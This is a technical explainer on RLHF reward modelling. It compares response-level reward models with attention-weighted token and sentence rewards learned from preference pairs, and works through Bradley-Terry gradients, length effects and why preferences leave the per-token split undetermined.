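# Attention-weighted token rewards learned from response-level preferences, and how they compare with response-level reward models

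## Preference pairs, response scores and the problem of crediting tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, but people judge its output by reading two finished responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The score applies to the whole response and doesn't show how much each token contributed. Attention-weighted token rewards are one proposed remedy. They express the response's score as a weighted sum of rewards for single tokens, with weights taken from a transformer's attention, so that ordinary preference pairs can train a reward for every token.

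### Collecting preferences and turning them into scores

Preference data starts with a prompt and two or more responses sampled from a model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the usual interface as a Likert scale, for example one with five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight steps, which rules out a tie. Most training runs use only which response won, not how strongly it was preferred.

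Annotators can also compare more than two responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the earliest work to apply the approach to large pretrained language models, used choices among four responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, which are far from independent because they share a prompt. Shuffling them into the dataset as separate examples made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI's team put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

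The judgements have biases that matter when tracing a preference back to individual tokens. Lambert lists prefix bias, where the beginning of a response has an outsized effect on the choice, and a bias towards verbosity. A preference pair doesn't show whether either bias affected the choice. Annotators could label individual tokens instead, and some researchers have designed algorithms for such labels, but they are more complicated to collect. That is much of the appeal of deriving token rewards from response-level preferences.

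The Bradley-Terry model connects choices to scores. Give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the choices that people actually made. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, this Bradley-Terry loss is

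$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon have phases?" Response A reads, "The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and as the Moon orbits, the share of that half facing Earth changes. The dark part is the Earth's shadow." The first sentence is right, but the second is false because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. Response B reads, "The Moon looks different on different nights." An annotator picks A because it at least explains something. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of about 0.69 for the annotator's choice and a loss of about 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been about 1.17.

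The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $-(1 - 0.69) = -0.31$. A training step therefore pushes A's score up and B's score down with equal force, and the force shrinks as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability of winning. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss. The data therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* fixed it by normalising the rewards to mean zero and variance one. The false sentence is in A, the preferred response, so the loss pushes up the score of the response that contains it.

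### The response-level reward model

To build the usual reward model, developers take a trained language model and attach a scalar head, a small linear layer that maps a vector to one number. A transformer, the network behind current language models, computes a vector called a hidden state at every token position. The reward model keeps only the one at the last token, typically the marker that ends the response, and computes

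$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T,$$

with $h_T$ the final hidden state and $w$ the weights of the head. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed this recipe with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters: its reward model began as the supervised summarisation model plus a randomly initialised head. The same head could produce a number at any earlier position too. But the Bradley-Terry loss only ever touches the last output, so training gives the earlier numbers no particular meaning.

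The last hidden state can reflect the whole response because of attention, the operation that moves information between positions. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector (unrelated to the value function below) from the vector at each position. To update position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position $j$, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d$, and passes the results through a softmax, $\alpha_{tj} = \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}) \,/\, \sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})$. The resulting weights are non-negative and sum to one. For example, scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at $t$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight on every later position to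 zero, so the vector at token $t$ depends only on that token and the ones before it. Under that mask, only the last position can draw on the entire response, so developers read the score there. A real transformer has many layers, each with many attention heads that have their own weights, so "the attention weight on a token" is ambiguous unless one specifies a head and a layer or a way to average them.

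### One action per response, or one per token

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which in RLHF is the language model being trained. Text generation can fit this scheme in two ways.

One approach treats the entire response as a single action. The state is the prompt $x$, the model produces $y$ in one step, and the episode ends with the reward $r(x,y)$. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where a player pulls an arm and collects the payout.

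The other approach treats each token as an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and all tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, with no randomness, and the episode ends at the end-of-sequence marker. The final token receives the reward model's score, and every earlier token receives zero.

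In standard RLHF, developers learn the reward as if the whole response were one action, then optimise the policy token by token. Rafailov and colleagues call this "an interesting contradiction". The treatment of the KL penalty shows that it causes no error in the total reward.

That penalty exists because a policy trained on the reward model alone can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The charge is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the bandit view it is one deduction per response, the form that *REBEL* (2024), a proposal for a simpler alternative to the usual algorithms, uses:

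$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

In the token view, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it out, every token carries its own deduction and the last one also carries the score:

$$r_t = -\beta\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

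The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the $r_t$ add up to exactly $R(x,y)$. Only the timing of the rewards differs. With $\beta = 0.05$, which *REBEL* uses for summarisation, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.6 and the reference model 0.3 receives a penalty of $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035. So ordinary RLHF already gives a small reward at every token, but this reward measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model and doesn't show whether the token was good.

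### From rewards to updates

The algorithms that train the policy mostly share one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely after prefix $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the step in that direction.

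Its definition takes two steps. The return-to-go $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from token $t$ to the end. (RLHF normally applies no discount for delay. Lambert argues that there is no principled reason to weight a token by its distance from the end when the score concerns the whole text.) The value function $V(s_t)$ is the average return-to-go when the policy continues from prefix $s_t$. The advantage of a token is how much better things stand after writing it than they stood on average before:

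$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $V(s_t)$ does not depend on which token comes next. It only takes out noise.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that early RLHF made standard. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a separate value model, a second network of similar size, predicts $V$ at every token. From these PPO computes advantages and takes one or more gradient steps on

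$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving any push once it has become 20% more likely, which keeps a single batch from moving the policy too far. The value model trains alongside, by regression on the returns that the policy actually obtained. Both *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* initialise it from the reward model.

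Newer methods such as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drop the value model. They sample several responses to the same prompt, compare each response's score with the group average (in RLOO, the average of the other responses), and give every token in a response the same advantage.

### Credit inside one response

In the Moon example, suppose the policy writes response A during training, the reward model scores it 1.2, and the average score for this prompt is 0.5. If we ignore the KL term, a method that gives all tokens the same advantage, without further scaling, assigns +0.7 to each. The false sentence "The dark part is the Earth's shadow" follows a good one, so its tokens also get +0.7 and the update makes it more likely.

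This is not a bias, because the error averages out over enough samples. Sometimes the policy will write the good first sentence and stop there, or follow it with something true, and those responses might score 1.8. The false sentence then has a lower average score than its alternatives, and its probability falls. But this takes many samples, because the rest of the response adds noise. If the $n$ sentences of a response make independent and equally variable contributions to the score, the advantage on any one sentence's tokens has $n$ times the variance of that sentence's own contribution. In a ten-sentence answer, nine tenths of the variance in the training signal for a sentence comes from the other nine. Lambert likewise notes that return estimates vary more when rewards are sparse, although he is describing a reward of 0 or 1, which is coarser than a reward model's score.

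A good value function would fix most of this without token rewards. Suppose $V$ is 0.5 at the prompt and 1.8 after the first sentence, and the finished response scores 1.2. The advantages then sum to +1.3 over the tokens of the first sentence and −0.6 over those of the second. The total is still 0.7, but the false sentence now gets negative credit. PPO assigns credit to tokens in this way whenever its value model is accurate, so the claim that RLHF with a final score "cannot" do so is too strong.

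Training an accurate value model is the hard part. It has to learn from the same final scores while the policy keeps changing, and Lambert observes that researchers have not settled on best practices for training one from a language model. PPO usually computes advantages with Generalized Advantage Estimation, which relies heavily on the value model. The method adds up the value model's prediction errors at the current and later tokens, multiplying each error by a factor $\lambda$ for every token of distance. At the $\lambda = 0.95$ that *REBEL* lists for its PPO runs, an error in predicting the final score contributes $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of its size to the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. Credit for early tokens in a long response therefore depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions, and it is poor while those predictions are poor. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes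 the fading but brings back the noise from everything that came later in the response.

A reward of −0.6 assigned directly to the false sentence would have the right sign from the first batch, before the value model had learned anything. A separate question is whether a model can learn to assign that reward when its training data records only that A was preferred to B.

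## How a preference loss is split into attention-weighted token rewards

The Bradley-Terry loss requires only one score per response, however the model computes it. A reward model can therefore output a number for every token, combine the numbers into a response score with an aggregation function, and train on ordinary preference pairs. The gradient passes back through this function to each token, so the choice of function determines how the credit for one comparison spreads over the tokens.

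### Plain sums

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the simplest rule, a plain sum. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Their reward network gives each time step a reward $r(o_t,a_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is what it does. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

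$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t r(o_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator turns this into $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed rewards of the two clips. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a sum of rewards in place of the single output that a response-level reward model gives at the last token. Every step has weight one in the sum. Christiano and colleagues remark that leaving out discounting amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when things happen in the clip.

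With a sum, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward in the preferred clip is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the Moon example $p$ was 0.69, so the slope is $-0.31$ for every token in response A. A training step would therefore push up all of their rewards, including those in the false sentence about the Earth's shadow. This pair alone doesn't separate the two sentences, so the network has to learn the difference from other pairs, in which similar false claims appear more often in losing responses than in winning ones, and generalise across them.

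Sums also behave differently on text than on video clips. When two clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to every step raises both sums equally, so the predicted preference stays the same, just as it does when a constant is added to every score in a response-level model. But if one response has 40 tokens and the other 60, adding 0.1 per token raises their scores by 4 and 6, which changes the predicted preference. If annotators tend to pick the longer response, a model can lower its loss just by raising all its token rewards.

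### Averages and soft extremes

*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts with the sum of token rewards and tests three replacements for it on language models: an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. The paper restricts every token reward to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the length problem of sums worse because an extra token can never lower the score. In the paper's example, two responses have 5 and 15 tokens, and every token has reward 1. The sums are therefore 5 and 15, and the longer response scores higher only because of its length.

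Their average is

$$R = \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $C$ is the average length of the responses under comparison. The factor $C$ is the same for all of them and only keeps the scores on the same scale as a sum. In the example $C$ is 10 and both responses score 10.

(They can also train on more than two responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response wins against all the others, the next best wins against the remainder, and so on. With two responses and a sum it reduces to the loss that Christiano and colleagues used.)

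The soft maximum comes from a different thought. One of the tasks was to write short prompts that make a language model classify text correctly, and there a single apt word may matter more than several mediocre ones. The formula is

$$R = C\,\beta \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp(r_t/\beta),$$

and the soft minimum has $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$. As printed, neither removes the length effect. If all $T$ tokens have the same reward $r$, the soft maximum equals $C(r + \beta \log T)$, which grows with $T$. At $\beta = 2$, the value in their experiments, the 5-token and 15-token responses score about 42 and 64. That gap of 22 is more than double the gap that the sum produces. The soft minimum gives about −22 and −44, which favours the short response just as heavily. Since token rewards between 0 and 1 can move either score by at most 10 in this example, length decides the comparison whatever the tokens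 are. Yang and colleagues call the soft minimum "not confounded by individual lengths", but that would only hold if the formula divided the sum inside the logarithm by $T$. The problem didn't touch their prompt-writing task, where every prompt had five tokens. It could have affected their other task, summarisation.

Averaging has the intended effect, but it gives each token the same fixed share whether the response's quality depends on one sentence or is spread evenly.

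### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let a network learn the shares. Their model, again for simulated robots, scores a segment of $H$ steps as

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, r_t,$$

where the reward $r_t$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. They give two reasons for departing from the plain sum. A robot's current state may leave out relevant history, so the reward should depend on earlier steps too. And people who judge an episode lean heavily on its most remarkable moments, so equal weights are a poor model of the judge.

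Conditioning the reward on history adds nothing new for text, because the state is already the entire prefix. The method does add weights computed from the whole response. In the response "The answer is 12. No, that's wrong, it's 15," the reward at "12" can't reflect the later correction, but the weights can, by being small for "12" and large for "15".

The architecture gets both properties from attention. First, a causal transformer reads the segment and produces a vector $x_t$ at each step that depends only on the steps so far. A final layer, which Kim and colleagues call the preference attention layer, then maps each $x_t$ to a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. Here the value is a single number instead of a vector, and that number is the reward $r_t$. This layer has no causal mask, so each position $i$ attends to the whole segment, later steps included, and outputs a weighted average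 of the rewards:

$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \alpha_{it}\, r_t, \qquad \alpha_{it} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}.$$

The segment's score is the mean of these $H$ outputs. Swapping the order of summation gives

$$R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \alpha_{it}.$$

The weight on step $t$ is the average attention it receives from all positions. The preference attention layer has only one head, which avoids having to choose among the many heads and layers of a language model. The network is small, with one causal layer of four heads followed by the preference attention layer.

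Kim and colleagues present the weighted sum as a generalisation of the plain sum, in which every weight is 1. Their architecture cannot produce those weights, because softmax weights add up to one. With equal attention, each weight is $1/H$ and the score is a mean. The difference is harmless in their experiments, because all segments have 100 steps and the rewards can absorb a constant factor of 100. But responses from a language model vary in length, which Yang and colleagues raise as an objection to the method, along with the extra modelling and training that learned weights require.

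To train a policy, Kim and colleagues run the model over the preceding steps, use $r_t$ as the reward for step $t$, and discard the attention weights. They mention using the weights in reinforcement learning only as future work. The policy therefore maximises the unweighted sum of the $r_t$, which the preference loss never fitted to anyone's choices.

### The gradients

Write $R_c$ and $R_r$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $p = \sigma(R_c - R_r)$ for the probability of the observed choice. As before, the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log p$ has slope $-(1-p)$ in $R_c$ and $+(1-p)$ in $R_r$. Because $R$ is a weighted sum, raising $r_t$ by a small amount raises $R$ by $w_t$ times that amount. For a token of the preferred response this gives

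$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_t} = -(1-p)\,w_t.$$

For the weights, take the simple case of a single query. Each token then has one logit $u_t$, the number that goes into the softmax, and $w_t = \exp(u_t)/\sum_j \exp(u_j)$. Raising $u_t$ increases $w_t$ at the rate $w_t(1-w_t)$ and decreases every other weight $w_j$ at the rate $w_t w_j$. Adding up the effects on the score,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial u_t} = w_t(1-w_t)\,r_t - \sum_{j \neq t} w_t w_j\, r_j = w_t\,(r_t - R),$$

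and so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_t} = -(1-p)\,w_t\,(r_t - R).$$

Both gradients change sign for the rejected response. The Preference Transformer has $H$ queries rather than one, so each pair of positions has its own logit $q_i \cdot k_t$. The gradient with respect to this logit is $-(1-p)\,\alpha_{it}(r_t - z_i)/H$, which has the same form as in the single-query case, with the local average $z_i$ in place of $R$.

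Training moves against the gradient, which is negative for every token reward in the preferred response, so it raises all of them, whether the tokens were good or bad. If the token rewards were simply summed, each would receive a gradient of size $1-p$. The attention weights instead divide a total of $1-p$ among the tokens, so the total gradient is no larger for a 500-token response than for a 5-token one.

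In the preferred response, the logit gradient moves attention weight from tokens whose reward is below the response's score to tokens whose reward is above it. In the rejected response, it moves weight in the opposite direction.

The two gradients form a loop. If a token in a winning response has a reward slightly above the response's score, its logit rises, and so does its weight. The larger weight means a larger upward push on the token's reward at the next step, which moves the reward further above the score and raises the logit again. In a losing response, the same loop drives a low reward lower and gives it more weight. A model trained this way should therefore put weight on the best moments of responses it scores highly and the worst moments of those it scores poorly. Kim and colleagues show two segments from a maze task that fit this. The weight spikes where the robot turns towards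 the goal in a successful run and where it flips over in a failed one.

The loop slows as the model fits the data, because $1-p$ shrinks. It also stops when one token has nearly all the weight, since $R$ is then almost equal to $r_t$ and the logit gradient disappears. Tokens with weights near zero get almost no gradient on their rewards or logits, so their rewards barely change unless other data moves them through the network's shared parameters. If all rewards start out nearly equal, small accidental differences can determine which token gains the most weight, so different training runs may split the same response scores differently.

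### One pair, one step

Consider two responses of three tokens each. The preferred one has token rewards 0.2, 1.0 and −0.4 and logits 0, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the score is

$$0.212 \times 0.2 + 0.576 \times 1.0 + 0.212 \times (-0.4) \approx 0.53.$$

The rejected response has rewards 0.2, −0.6 and 0.3 and equal logits, so each weight is one third and the score is about −0.03. The preferred response scores 0.57 higher, which gives $p \approx 0.64$ and a loss of about 0.45. The gradient of the loss with respect to this difference has magnitude $1-p$, or 0.36.

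The middle token of the preferred response has a reward gradient of $-0.36 \times 0.576 \approx -0.21$, compared with $-0.08$ for each of its neighbours. Its logit gradient is $-0.36 \times 0.576 \times (1.0 - 0.53) \approx -0.10$. The third token's reward is far below the score, so its logit gradient is positive, $-0.36 \times 0.212 \times (-0.4 - 0.53) \approx +0.07$. In the rejected response, every reward has the same gradient, $+0.12$, because the weights are equal.

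Now take one step of size 1 against these gradients, treating the rewards and logits as if they were free parameters. (In a real model the step changes network parameters that all tokens share, so the rewards wouldn't move this cleanly.)

| Response | Token | Reward | Logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0 → −0.03 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Preferred | 2 | 1.00 → 1.21 | 1 → 1.10 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
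| Preferred | 3 | −0.40 → −0.32 | 0 → −0.07 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0 → −0.03 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| Rejected | 2 | −0.60 → −0.72 | 0 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Rejected | 3 | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0 → −0.04 | 0.33 → 0.32 |

The scores are now about 0.73 and −0.17, $p$ has risen from 0.64 to 0.71, and the loss has fallen from 0.45 to 0.34. The middle token of the preferred response will get 61% of the next reward push, up from 58%, but its push will be smaller in absolute terms (0.18, down from 0.21) because the model now predicts the choice better.

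Like the false sentence about the Earth's shadow, the third token of the preferred response is something bad inside a response that won. The step moved its reward in the wrong direction, from −0.40 to −0.32. Its attention weight also fell, so the token now lowers the score less, and later steps will push its reward up less. But no step on this pair alone can make the reward more negative, because that takes losing responses that contain something similar.

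A policy trained on $r_t$ without the weights can learn to favour a response that the reward model ranks lower. In the example, another response with rewards −0.5, 1.0 and −0.6 and logits 0, 3 and 0 would have a weight of 0.91 on its middle token. It would score 0.86, above the preferred response's original 0.53, but its unweighted rewards would add up to −0.1, against 0.8 for the preferred response.

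### Sentences instead of tokens

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, first applied the Preference Transformer's objective to a language model's tokens. This did no better than a response-level reward model. However, they noticed that the largest weighted rewards fell on tokens at sentence boundaries, so they assigned rewards to sentences.

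The failed attempt is weaker evidence than it looks. The token-weight formula printed by Qiu and colleagues averages over the keys for a fixed query, whereas Kim and colleagues average over the queries for a fixed key. Softmax weights over the keys add up to one, so the printed formula gives every token the weight $1/T$ and the method reduces to a plain mean. The mistake may be only in the notation and not in the code.

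To build the sentence-level model, Qiu and colleagues split each response with SaT, a pretrained model that finds sentence boundaries, and cut any very long piece again at punctuation marks. They insert a special marker after each sentence. A language model with a scalar head then reads the whole text and outputs a number at every marker. The output after sentence $i$ is the prefix score $S_i$, and the output for the prompt alone is $S_0$.

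$S_i$ can't serve as a reward for sentence $i$, since it depends on everything up to that point. Qiu and colleagues therefore take the change:

$$r_i = S_i - S_{i-1}.$$

If the prefix scores of the Moon response are 0.5, 1.8 and 1.2, as in the earlier value-function example, the true sentence has reward +1.3 and the false one −0.6, the same as their advantages in that example. Unlike a value function, which is learned from final scores, the prefix scores must be learned from preferences between complete responses.

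Attention combines the changes. One head of the model computes a query $q_n$ from the complete response of $n$ sentences, another computes a key $k_i$ at each marker, and

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(S_i - S_{i-1}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q_n \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q_n \cdot k_j)}.$$

Both vectors also encode the sentence's position. A sentence is meant to count for more if the text up to that sentence is close in meaning to the full response. With a single query, the gradients derived above apply exactly, with sentences in place of tokens.

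When it comes to reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues part ways with Kim and colleagues: their formula for the advantage keeps the weight, so the last token of sentence $i$ receives $w_i r_i$ and the rewards in a response add up to its score. (Their pseudocode mentions only the unweighted $r_i$.)

### Why the weights have to be unequal

Suppose every sentence had the same constant weight $c$. Then the intermediate prefix scores cancel in pairs:

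$$c\,\big[(S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_1) + \dots + (S_n - S_{n-1})\big] = c\,(S_n - S_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so $S_0$ cancels in the score difference as well. This leaves $c$ times the output at the end of the response, which is an ordinary response-level reward model. The loss therefore doesn't depend on $S_1$ to $S_{n-1}$. One could still compute the changes between them and call these sentence rewards, but the model would have been trained only on its final output.

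Averaging weights every sentence in a response equally, but the weight, $1/n$, depends on the number of sentences $n$, so the score is $(S_n - S_0)/n$. If the prompt's score $S_0$ is 0, a two-sentence response that ends at 1.2 gets 0.6, and a four-sentence response that ends at 1.6 gets 0.4. The longer response therefore has the higher response-level score but the lower average. The prompt's score also no longer cancels when $n$ differs between the two responses. Qiu and colleagues test averaging as a variant and in one place describe it as reducing to a response-level model, which is true only for pairs with equal numbers of sentences.

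Regrouping the weighted sum by prefix score makes the role of the weights plain:

$$R = w_n S_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\,S_i - w_1 S_0.$$

Each intermediate prefix score counts in proportion to the difference between two neighbouring weights, so the loss can train $S_1$ to $S_{n-1}$ directly only when the weights are unequal.

Training doesn't always move the prefix scores in the right direction. If the two sentences of the Moon response have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its score is $0.4 \times 1.3 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.16$, which equals $0.6\,S_2 - 0.2\,S_1 - 0.4\,S_0$. Because the annotator preferred this response, training raises $S_2$ and lowers $S_1$. Lowering $S_1$ shifts credit from the true first sentence to the false second one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, training would raise $S_1$ instead. Whenever the weight rises from one sentence to the next, training on a preferred response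 lowers the score of the prefix that ends between them. Weights might often rise if the model works as intended, since later prefixes contain more of the full response and should resemble it more. But they don't have to, because the network learns its queries and keys.

Another variant that Qiu and colleagues tried avoids this by weighting the prefix scores themselves, $R = \sum_i w_i S_i$. Training then pushes up the score of every prefix of a winning response. But each $S_i$ is again a score for the whole text so far rather than for one sentence.

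### How the rules respond to length

We can append ten filler tokens, each with a reward of 0.1, to the preferred response from the worked pair, keeping the response's original rewards and logits.

| Aggregation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Softmax-weighted, filler logits 0 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Softmax-weighted, filler logits −3 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
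| Last token | no built-in rule | no built-in rule |

A sum rises with every token whose reward is positive. A mean falls with every token whose reward is below the current mean, so it penalises filler even when the filler is mildly good. The softmax-weighted score always lies between the lowest and highest token reward, however long the response is, and its reaction to filler depends on the logits. If the model has learned to give filler low logits, padding barely matters. If it hasn't, padding dilutes the score as it would in a mean. (The table holds the old logits fixed. In a model whose weights depend on the whole response, appending text could change those too.)

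A response-level model takes its score from the last token, so the score is not a sum or average over tokens and has no arithmetic dependence on length. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe, in which the outputs at all earlier tokens are ignored in both training and use. The network can still learn from the data that annotators like long responses, as can any of the other models.

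Normalised weights have a drawback too, because a thorough response may score no higher than a short one. Suppose each sentence of a response improves the prefix score by 0.3. A response-level model scores a five-sentence response 1.5 above the prompt and a one-sentence response 0.3 above it. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, both get 0.3, since a weighted average of equal numbers is that number. The longer response scores higher only if the network learns to assign larger changes to its sentences. Depending on the prompt, this can reduce verbosity or penalise completeness.

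*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) avoids the normalisation by multiplying the weighted sum by the response length. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the scaled log-ratio of policy to reference probability, as each token's reward. With $r_t$ as that reward for token $t$, the score becomes

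$$R = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, r_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $w_t$ the attention weight. If every weight is $1/T$, the length factor cancels it and the formula returns the plain sum of ordinary DPO. Attention can then shift emphasis between tokens without turning the total into an average, and the response to length is that of a sum again. *TGDPO* (2025) also puts a weight on each token's log-ratio but computes it from a separate token reward instead of from attention.

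## What the loss can and cannot determine about single tokens

All the aggregation rules produce a number for every token. Whether that number is right depends on what it should measure, and a token reward could reasonably measure at least four things.

### Four possible targets

Suppose a prompt asks for a calculation whose answer is 15, and the response "The answer is 12. No, that's wrong, it's 15." deserves a score of 1.0. "The answer is 15." deserves 1.5, "The answer is 12." deserves 0, and the muddled "The answer is 15. No, that's wrong, it's 15." deserves 0.4. What reward should the token "12" have?

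An annotator who had to mark individual words would mark "12" as a mistake and might give it −1.

The token's causal effect on the score, measured by swapping the token and keeping the rest of the response fixed, has the opposite sign. Changing the first "15" of the muddled response to "12" raises the score from 0.4 to 1.0, so the wrong number "12" has an effect of +0.6 relative to "15". Relative to "13", its effect would be about zero, because the correction works just as well there. A causal effect therefore only makes sense relative to a stated alternative.

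The reward could also be the change in the expected final score when the token is added, which depends on who writes the rest of the response. Suppose the training responses continue with "15" and stop 80% of the time, continue with "12" otherwise, and "12" is followed by a correction one time in ten. The expected score is then $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1.22$ before "12" and 0.1 after it, a change of −1.12.

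Finally, the reward could be the token's advantage under the policy being trained. When the only reward is a score at the end, with no KL penalty, the advantage is the change in expected score from before the token to after it, with the policy writing the rest of the response. If the policy gets the answer right half the time but corrects nine mistakes in ten, the expected score is 1.2 before "12" and 0.9 after it, so the advantage is −0.3.

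So the same token in the same response could have a reward of −1, +0.6, −1.12 or −0.3. Only expected-score changes and advantages are sure to add up to the response's score minus the expected score at the prompt. Causal effects often don't add up this way. For example, if a response states the right answer twice, deleting either statement changes little, but deleting both ruins the response.

### Why response-level pairs leave the split open

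Token rewards enter the Bradley-Terry loss only through the difference between the two responses' totals. Two sets of token rewards with the same differences in totals therefore have the same loss on every possible pair, and no amount of data can separate them. (The proofs here and in the next two subsections follow from the definitions and don't come from a published paper, except where a source is named.)

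For a plain sum, it is easy to write down all the alternatives. Let $s_t$ be the prefix before token $t$, so that $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ the complete response. Pick any function $\varphi$ of the prefix that is zero at the prompt and at complete responses, and define new rewards

$$r'_t = r_t + \varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t).$$

The added terms cancel in pairs when summed:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \varphi(s_{T+1}) - \varphi(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

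Every token reward may have changed, but every total is the same, and so is every predicted preference.

This freedom is as large as possible for text, because a prefix contains its whole history and so can be reached in only one way. For any rewards assigned to the tokens before the last, there is a $\varphi$ that produces them, with the last token's reward making up the rest of the total. Setting $\varphi$ at each incomplete prefix to minus the sum of the rewards so far moves the entire score onto the last token, which gives the response-level reward model.

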